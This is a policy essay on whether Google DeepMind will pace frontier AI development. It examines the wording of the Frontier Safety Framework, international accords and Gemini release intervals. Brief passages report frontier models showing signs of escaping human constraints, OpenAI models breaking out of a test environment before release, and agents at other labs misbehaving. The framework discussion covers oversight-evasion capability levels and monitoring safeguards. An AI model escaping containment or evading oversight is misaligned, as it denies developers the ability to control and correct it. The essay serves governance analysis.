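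Further measures remain possible. The one-page accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Trump said he was considering a committee of about ten people to monitor the industry, though he did not settle what powers it would have. Amodei, who also signed, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". At the same event, Huang rejected the idea that safety had to slow the technology down.

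The companies' most senior leaders had agreed on self-regulation within three weeks of Amodei's call to slow down. This weakened the case for expecting government backing to turn that call into an agreement, because Amodei's second step depends on the American government more than on any other, and that government had just chosen the mildest arrangement available.

In a second attempt on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two would limit progress directly. He also argued that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that following it should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s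 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A law like this would deal with several obstacles for Google. It would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed, and Google would not need a private deal with its competitors. Amodei's request that Congress write rules also tests Hassabis's position, because Hassabis had warned in October against writing them too early.

### Whether other states might join

Britain matters more than its size suggests because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would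 cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The independent checks and the disclosure of incidents overlap with Amodei's first step, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the compact's four subjects don't include a limit on how quickly companies improve their models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. If the talks take a year or more, Google DeepMind may face no new British rules until shortly before Hassabis expects AGI. Britain's proposal is good evidence that the British government wants to discuss control of AI, but weaker evidence that it would order its most important AI company to slow down.

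China's recent statements are more surprising. On 3 November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to 凤凰网. Later that month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

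These statements weaken the common argument that slowing down is pointless because China's leaders don't take the danger seriously. But an essay in the party's main journal isn't an offer to negotiate, and China could respond to the same fears by regulating its own companies more strictly while still trying to catch up with American ones.

The hardest part may be what China would want in return. If both countries slowed down equally, American labs would keep their lead, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. It might reasonably ask for access to advanced chips as compensation. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He thinks the controls give American companies enough of a lead to be more cautious, but they also rule out the most obvious concession the United States could offer.

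Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that American caution alone would not be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Lifland proposes that American labs pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed because China seemed determined to race, the labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

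This is almost the reverse of what Hassabis told Chang, because Lifland thinks one country's pause might lead to a wider agreement. Lifland's approach carries the risk that China would use the time to catch up, but the pause could be limited to a few months and end on a date announced in advance. Hassabis's condition avoids that risk but gives nobody a reason to pause first.

The American and Chinese governments have made a much smaller start. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in a footnote to his second essay. The two governments will have to decide what counts as an incident and which officials should take the calls, though the hotline won't slow AI development.

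## What Google DeepMind's written safety rules say about stopping

The accord that Pichai signed in September 2026 left Google largely to police itself. Google already had written rules for doing so in its Frontier Safety Framework, which explains how the company tests its most capable models for severe risks and responds to what it finds. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists Hassabis, who has spoken about slowing down, among the leaders who oversaw the second version. The first version, from May 2024, described putting development on hold, but the current one doesn't.

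### How the framework works

The current version is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April. It centers on critical capability levels. Each is the minimum ability at which a model without added safeguards would pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google has set these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model reaches one of the tracked levels if it is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

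Google runs early-warning tests for these abilities before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Each critical level has an alert threshold slightly below it, so a model should reach the threshold before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually consisting of two kinds of safeguard. Security safeguards stop people from stealing or altering the model's weights. Deployment safeguards, such as monitoring and training the model to refuse dangerous requests, limit what people can do with it.

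If a model reaches a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate governance function" must accept the safety case before the model is released. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named three bodies that might approve response plans: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.1 mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no council, so outsiders can't tell who could refuse a release, or whether Pichai could overrule a refusal.

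The timing of the tests has also become less definite. In 2024 Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in method, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 has no fixed interval. Google still checks models during development "as appropriate", but it has to complete the full assessment only before the first outside release, so a model that never left the company might not get one. Tyre found much the same gap in Hassabis's proposed standards body.

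### If a model sped up AI research

The levels for AI research matter most for a slowdown. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and if AI progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

Google might learn from its tests, or from its own records of how quickly research was going, that a Gemini model had reached the acceleration level. It would then be expected to protect the model's weights at level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, for example by preventing any one employee from accessing them alone. It would also need an approved safety case before releasing the model to the public or using it in a "high-risk internal deployment", which Google defines to include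 automating AI research.

This last requirement could slow the company down. If the safety case failed, Google would have to stop using the model to automate its research, which would slow recursive self-improvement. Of the current rules, the requirement comes closest to what *Pacing the Frontier* calls for.

But Google requires these safeguards for deployment, "not [for] further development", which depends only on adequate security for the weights. The policy would stop Google from letting an untrustworthy model build its successor, but human researchers could still train that model further, or build the successor without its help, as fast as they could.

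The level may also come too late to be much use as a warning. In the first version, a model reached the equivalent level if it "could" significantly accelerate research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 changed the wording to "can or has been used" and gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace. Since version 3.0 the wording has been only "has been used", without a number. Taken literally, this means a model reaches the level only after AI progress has sped up.

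The baseline is vague too. Progress twice as fast as in 2020–2024 would clearly meet the example in version 2.0. But if Google compared that progress with a more recent period that was already 1.5 times as fast as 2020–2024, the increase would be only about a third, which Google might not call substantial.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was already automating some components of the work with people still involved. This is compatible with Kavukcuoglu's November remark that AI was helping to build its successors, if its contribution is still fairly small. But because the rules set no numerical threshold, outsiders can't easily tell how much larger that contribution would have to be before Google had to act.

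### The nearest thing to "near AGI"

Hassabis has usually tied slowing down to the approach of AGI, but version 3.1 doesn't mention AGI. Google DeepMind did mention it when announcing version 2.0, saying that version set out stronger security "on the path to AGI". It also said that choosing the right thresholds would need input from broader society, including governments.

The automation level is the framework's best substitute for a test of whether AGI is near. If a model could replace any of Google's capabilities teams, few people would deny that AGI was near, even if the model failed Hassabis's Einstein Test. Google could also test for this level by checking whether a model had done a particular team's work and how much that had cost.

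The prescribed response, however, is mainly to guard the model more closely. Google recommends RAND's security level 4, which may involve isolating the weights and securing data centres further, and emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. The safety case would apply as before. The response does not require Google to train its next model more slowly.

In version 2.0's list of future work, Google DeepMind said that models at the AI research levels might require "measures beyond security and deployment mitigations", so that safety measures and social institutions could keep adapting if AI development accelerated. A slowdown is an obvious candidate. The company said it was researching suitable responses, but versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain neither this passage nor any results of that research.

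Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists AI progress becoming too fast for human oversight and governance among the main threats from automated research. Hassabis gave a very similar reason at Davos for wanting a slower pace.

### How the promise of a hold disappeared

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold" further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests. The second option gave the company some flexibility, but both were meant to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security or went into use without appropriate deployment safeguards.

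Nine months later, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) turned the promise into an option. If the readily available safeguards might not be enough, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped that sentence, and version 3.1 did not restore it.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | Dependence on other developers | Level for faster AI research |
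|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Google "would" put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols with the same aim | None stated | A model could greatly speed up research, e.g. tripling algorithmic progress |
| 2.0, February 2025 | The response plan "may" include a hold on either | Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend" on others | A model can speed up, or has sped up, AI progress, e.g. twofold |
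| 3.0, September 2025 | Release needs approval; no explicit hold on development | Google may compare its risks and security with others' | A model has substantially sped up AI progress |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

Google replaced the sentence with a list of conditions under which it will consider a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". Presumably the risk is unacceptable if a model fails them, which implies that development or deployment has to stop. The rules explicitly require approval before the release of a model that has reached a critical level. Development would have to stop only if Google judged the security of the model's weights inadequate, and even that is not stated explicitly.

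Google made other parts of the framework stricter over the same period. Version 3.0 extended safety cases to large-scale internal uses of models at the AI research levels. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for dangerous misuse abilities, adding protection against insiders. It also removed the words "for example" from the conditions for acceptable risk, so they read more like requirements.

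The changes support the complaint of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers that Google DeepMind had backed away from its commitments to pause. In 2024 Google had said what it would do, and such a statement is useful to a company that wants rivals to believe it would pause. Version 2.0 said only "may", which committed Google to nothing, so a defender could fairly say that losing that sentence mattered little, since Google can stop a training run whenever it likes.

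### What still depends on rivals

Google published its clearest written condition about rivals in February 2025, in version 2.0 of the framework. It warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this made the whole framework optional if competitors didn't do the same.

Version 3.0 removed that clause. Google kept the weaker point that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them. This is true of security. If thieves can't steal Gemini's weights but can steal those of an equally capable model elsewhere, Google's precautions achieve much less.

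Rivals can still affect what the rules require. When Google decides whether safeguards against misuse are good enough for release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack is 1% without highly capable models and 4% once one is on sale with weak safeguards. The first company to release such a model adds three percentage points. The second might add only half a point and could reasonably call its contribution small, as could the third. The rule would therefore restrain the first company much more than later ones.

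Comparing models in this way is sensible because keeping a product off the market does little good if customers can buy the same dangerous ability from another company. Google also doesn't list this comparison among the considerations for AI research levels, where the effects of one lab's internal work may not depend on what others sell. But for security at every critical level, Google may accept weaker protection than recommended if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

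Hassabis has promised to slow down if others would, but the framework lets Google accept weaker safeguards if others are careless. The framework's condition is much easier to meet than his, because it requires only one careless competitor and no agreement.

### Gemini's cyber warnings

Gemini models have crossed an alert threshold several times, most often for hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes an early version of the hacking test, which had eight challenges covering reconnaissance, making and using tools, and avoiding detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the threshold in 2025, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, at which it would help enough with major cyberattacks to cause additional severe harm.

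Gemini 3 Pro also crossed the alert threshold that November. Google tested the model on challenges at the level of an experienced security professional. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first set, but none of the 13 in a second set from beginning to end. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, kept its safeguards in place and judged the model fit for release.

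This decision was probably reasonable. The second set of results suggests that the model was still far from able to do the hardest work, and the framework doesn't call for a halt at an alert threshold. But ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that the next model crossed the same threshold, again without reaching the critical level. An alert is supposed to warn that a model may reach that level before the next assessment. After several models have set it off, it is no longer much help in judging how close the danger is.

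Google can change its thresholds, as it did for biology. It initially couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons of mass destruction, but after further analysis it concluded that the model hadn't. It then revised the framework to focus more on the harm a model would cause in the real world. Under the new definitions, Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach even the alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA. It showed no significant improvement on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories.

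Google had evidence for the new result, since experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but rarely new or detailed enough to help someone with limited resources. Google also kept its biological safeguards as a precaution. Still, Google wants to release the model and also decides when to change the thresholds. Version 3.1 of its rules explicitly lets it adjust an alert threshold when it considers a model still far from the critical level.

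In September 2026, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at first and gave it to vetted cyber defenders, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. This is good evidence that Google will delay a public release for safety reasons, but it is no evidence that Google paused development. Another Gemini 4 model, Carbon, went on general release on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

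### The Seoul commitment

Google made a stronger promise on 21 May 2024, four days after publishing version 1.0, when it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to "develop or deploy" a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds.

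The promise is voluntary and lets each company choose its own thresholds. But it covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. In version 2.0, Google said that its precautions might depend on what others did. That is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop an intolerably risky model, even though Google DeepMind cited the Seoul commitments when announcing that version.

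Removing that clause brought the framework closer to the Seoul commitment, but removing the hold on development moved it further away. The current rules fit the commitment well for public releases. For development, Google could argue that outsiders can't misuse a model they have no access to, so the risk stays below the threshold as long as nobody steals the weights. This argument is convincing for a model that could help someone make a virus, but much less so for one that might act against its own developers, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test environment before release.

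Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is closer to a compulsory halt than anything in the framework, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But like the framework, it leaves the first judgement of what is acceptable to the company.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies, including their conditions for halting deployment and development, which makes Google's omission easy to see. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement overall, but calls its governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Critics had already accused Google in 2025 of breaking a related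 promise of openness by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (Fortune, 2025).

Google could close the main gap by adding one sentence that restores its 2024 promise to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready, and applies it to the AI research levels. It could do this without waiting for its competitors, because it made the original promise without them.

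## The Gemini release record

Google no longer promises in its written rules to pause development, but its release dates give some idea of how fast it has moved in practice. In the year Hassabis talked most about slowing down, Google released its best models less often than OpenAI or Anthropic did, although it had been trying to release them sooner.

### Gemini models since December 2023

The dates below come from Google's log of changes to the Gemini API, which developers use to access its models. Dates for November 2026 come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the log. The table includes a model only if it was the top general-purpose model in the log at the time and had a new number or name. It leaves out the cheaper Flash models, models for images or speech, and updates that kept the same number. A preview (or "experimental" release) is open to developers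 before Google considers the model finished.

| Model | Preview | General release | Days since the previous model opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Not marked | 13 December 2023 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 April 2024 | 23 May 2024 | 118 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | None | 302 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 17 June 2025 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | None | 238 |
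| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | None | 93 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (selected partners only) | 13 October 2026 | 236 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | None | 10 November 2026 | 28 |

The last column gives the number of days between successive models first becoming available to any developer, so it excludes Argon's restricted preview. The seven intervals average 152 days, or about five months, with no clear trend.

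No new model of this class had a general release in the sixteen months from June 2025 to October 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was still in preview when Google replaced it with 3.1 Pro after 111 days. Yet 3 Pro was a serious product. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI answered it in December with GPT-5.2, a "code red" release.

### After the statements of January, July and September

Hassabis said at Davos on 20 January 2026 that a slightly slower pace might be good. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 days later. It then released no new model of this class for 236 days, almost exactly as long as the gap before Gemini 3 Pro.

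His essay on a standards body appeared on 14 July. A week later Google confirmed that it had started pre-training Gemini 4, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Google called this run its most ambitious yet. On 23 July Pichai told investors that Gemini 4 would use a significantly larger base model.

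In September Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's slowdown plan. Less than three weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's new frontier model as "rolling out soon" in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and he opened it to everyone on 13 October. Carbon followed after 28 days, the shortest interval in the table. Google also released two cheaper models, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promised "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. Google had then released four Gemini 4 models in 36 days. On 1 December it announced that it would retire Argon on the 15th, nine weeks after the model's general release.

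The interval between major models grew after January and shrank after September. Neither change is much evidence about the effect of what Hassabis said, because a decision to slow down would take months to show up in release dates. Google must have nearly finished 3.1 Pro by the time he spoke at Davos, and its employees were already using Argon in September.

The table's rule also leaves out a lot of activity. On 19 May, 153 days after the previous main Flash model, Google released 3.5 Flash, which it described as its most intelligent model for sustained work on coding and agent tasks. It released 3.6 Flash 63 days later, 3.7 Flash 23 days after that and 3.8 Flash another 20 days later. Google's Flash releases therefore sped up during the summer in which Hassabis published his essay.

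### OpenAI and Anthropic by the same rule

A fair comparison can start with Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025. All three statements came after it, and OpenAI's best model is hard to identify before GPT-5 because the company sold two overlapping families of models. The next table covers the 329 days from Gemini 3 Pro's release to Argon's general release. It leaves out smaller models, coding specialists and models available only to selected partners.

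| Company | Top models and when the public could use them | Intervals in days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 Pro (18 November), 3.1 Pro (19 February), 4 Argon (13 October) | 93, 236 | 165 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (11 December), GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 84, 49, 77, 56 | 67 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September) | 73, 70, 42, 12, 84 | 56 |

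Anthropic's dates are from its *Release notes*. The dates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 are from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the date for GPT-5.5 is from AI News Today.

By this measure, OpenAI released top models about two and a half times as often as Google. Anthropic, whose chief executive made the September call for a slowdown, released them about three times as often as Google and has since released another, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

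The averages depend partly on how companies name their models. Anthropic launched Fable, a new and more powerful line, 12 days after Opus 4.8, an ordinary update. If the table left out Opus 4.8, Anthropic's average would rise to 70 days, about the same as OpenAI's and still much shorter than Google's.

### Why release dates are a poor measure of pace

A lab can hold back its best model and keep developing it. In April 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 while admitting that it was weaker than the unreleased Mythos, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. The table of releases shows a routine update that month, although Anthropic already had a stronger model.

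Google's staff likewise had Argon before its customers did. Tulsee Doshi, who heads Gemini products, told Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, that many employees had been relying on it in recent weeks for "their hardest coding and research problems". Some of those problems presumably concerned the next Gemini. (Bloomberg reported that some employees found Argon's performance lacking, which Google called inaccurate.)

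Version numbers are no better as a guide to how much a model has improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose number suggests a small revision, improved much more on one test than on another. According to TechInformed, it scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar logical patterns, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score three months earlier. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, it scored 80.6%, up from 3 Pro's 76.2%.

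Test scores also can't exceed 100%. Once a model has scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2, no later model can double the result again, so a chart of the scores would have to flatten even if Google's models were improving faster than ever. A useful record of pace would need to add harder tests regularly and include models that a company uses only internally.

Computing power is more informative, because a lab has to commit it months before anyone sees a product. Hassabis said in an interview at Davos that DeepMind and Google Brain were merged partly because even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). With computing power that scarce, a decision to slow down would probably show first in the share used for training, which Google doesn't publish. In July, however, Google announced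 a larger base model and its most ambitious training run, which suggests that it was putting more into development during a gap of nearly eight months between releases.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google moved so fast in 2025 that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, tests and limits. The model was Google's most capable at the time, and anybody could try it from 25 March as an experimental release. In July 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public models, and it had made further promises about openness in Seoul in 2024.

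When journalists asked, Doshi explained that Google considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. She said that Google had already tested the model's safety internally.

Google's own log makes this defence look weak. On 4 April, ten days after the first release, Google introduced a preview with billing, so developers were paying for the model before Google had published a model card. General release came on 17 June, 84 days after the public first had access. If Google had kept to its stated plan, the card would have been nearly three months late by the ordinary meaning of "release".

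Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after it released 2.5 Pro without one on a Tuesday in March. Critics said the card had too little detail, particularly about tests by outsiders. In May, Pichai presented the quick launch as a good thing. He told developers in *Google I/O 2025* (Pichai, 2025) that Google was now as likely to ship its most intelligent model "on a Tuesday in March" as to save it for the conference, and that it wanted people to have its best models "ASAP".

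On 30 June, about sixty protesters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and held a mock trial of the company. PauseAI, which organised the protest, then asked its supporters to write to their members of parliament. This led to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which 63 UK parliamentarians signed on 29 August. They included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

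The letter accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust". It said the card came out a month after the release and contained no substantive detail about external evaluations. Google had also refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had taken part in the testing. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

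A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was meeting its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through safety checks by the institute and other outside testers. This answered the question Google had previously declined to answer, but it did not establish the more important point of whether the institute had tested 2.5 Pro before its public release.

Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on how strictly one reads them. Under the passages in the letter, companies should involve outside evaluators "as appropriate" and be open about "how, if at all," governments take part, with no deadline for a report. Google could defend itself on that wording. But a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and Google had the test results at launch, so publishing them on time would have taken little extra effort.

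Google has published safety documentation more promptly since then. It released the model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch in November 2025. The card for 3.1 Pro gave results "as of February 2026", the month of the release. Argon's safety report dates from October 2026, the month of its general release, though vetted partners had been using the model since 30 September.

The request for a definition of deployment has become more relevant because neither 3 Pro nor 3.1 Pro left preview. If Google had returned to Doshi's reasoning, it would not have had to publish a model card for either one. The Frontier Safety Framework already ties its full assessment to a model's first outside release, whatever Google calls it. Google could easily apply the same rule to publishing the card.

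### The delays of 2026

Many people expected Google to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026, but Pichai said there that the next major model would come in June. Google did not release it that month. By mid-July, there were online rumours that the model would arrive within 48 hours, but Bloomberg then reported that it was months behind schedule. Google's log contains no release of 3.5 Pro.

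Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro mainly because the model was not good enough at writing software. 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, says that Google updated its training data in late June to improve the model's coding but found the results disappointing. Ten current and former employees described the frustration of engineers, researchers and managers who feared losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) also gives coding as part of the cause.

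Other causes were Google's need to satisfy several layers of managers and to fit the model into Search, Maps and YouTube. 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱* adds bureaucracy, a shortage of computing power and the loss of staff, and Mills notes earlier reporting that poor morale contributed. *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how investors and Google's own researchers came to believe that the company was falling behind. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 5 August Hassabis was praising progress on Gemini 4 by name in his note to staff.

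None of these reports attributes the delay to a safety finding. The government's role is less clear. Google was discussing 3.5 Pro's abilities and the industry's safety standards with American officials, and a spokesperson called the talks productive. The talks may have taken some time, but nobody has reported that officials held the model back, and the poor coding results are enough to explain why Google delayed it.

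Safety precautions delayed Argon's public release by 13 days. During that time, vetted cyber defenders used the model while Google took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process and promised wider access after more testing. If Google had released 3.5 Pro at the end of June as planned, customers would have had a new top model 105 days before they got Argon. Weak coding and the other internal troubles seem to account for the first 92 of those days.

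Rivals' delays had more to do with safety and the government. The June crackdown took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, and the government's safety concerns forced the limited preview of GPT-5.6, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available*. OpenAI also gave its own reasons, writing that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model. It later scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over security problems, Mills reports. Google is not publicly known to have given up a finished model for safety reasons.

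Mills suggests that people may judge Google's extra time less harshly because agents at other labs misbehaved. That is generous, because although a longer wait could have given safety staff more time with each model, Google spent the summer trying to fix the coding and start a bigger training run. A lab that is late because its model is too weak will hurry once the model improves, and Google's four releases in 36 days look a lot like that.

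### Whether the record shows hypocrisy

In an interview recorded at Davos and published by Fortune in February, Hassabis said he was "very proud" of getting Google's "shipping culture" going, including "shipping things fast", though he also wanted the company to be thoughtful and rigorous about what it released. Someone who races only because others do might sound more reluctant. But the head of a lab also has to encourage his staff, whatever pace he would prefer for the industry, so neither these remarks nor the releases show that his wish for a slower pace is hypocritical.

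The larger problem with the charge is that Hassabis offered to slow down if others did. While rivals race, Google would keep releasing models whether or not it meant the promise. Someone who thought it 50% likely that Google would keep its promise should therefore still think so after each new Gemini, however fast the releases come. The release record can't refute the promise, and for the same reason Google can't cite its slow year as proof of good faith.

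Behaviour that differs between a sincere company and an insincere one would help show whether Google is sincere. Suppose a sincere Google would have a 40% chance of making a serious sacrifice for safety that its rivals avoided, and an insincere one a 10% chance. Seeing Google make that sacrifice would raise the estimated probability that it is sincere from 50% to 80%, since 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Not seeing it would lower the estimate from 50% to 40%, since 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sacrifice would be strong evidence of Google's sincerity, while the absence of one is only mild evidence against it.

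So far Google has made only small sacrifices of this kind. It held Argon back for 13 days, whereas OpenAI had cancelled a model and Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for about two months. The 2.5 Pro episode counts against Google more than any release date. Its promises of openness did not depend on what rivals did, and keeping them would have required little sacrifice, but it was still late in doing so. People who doubt that Google would keep a more demanding promise can reasonably cite this delay.

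Support for binding rules would be better evidence, because a company that secretly planned to race would not want a law that stopped it. Hassabis's proposal that models eventually have to pass tests before sale in the United States is some evidence of this kind, though his October warning against early regulation weakens it. Google would send a clearer signal by backing a specific legal limit on development, such as the speed limit on self-improving AI that Amodei proposed in November, and lobbying for it with the money it already spends in Washington.

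The best test is whether Google slows down once its rivals offer to. That test became possible only in September, when Amodei and Altman both said they wanted a slower pace. Google's autumn releases are weak evidence, because it had trained much of Gemini 4 before September and Anthropic kept releasing new models too. The model after Carbon would be better evidence. According to Kavukcuoglu, Google was already training the next Gemini in November. It could still cap the computing power for that run, let outsiders confirm the figure, and invite OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same.
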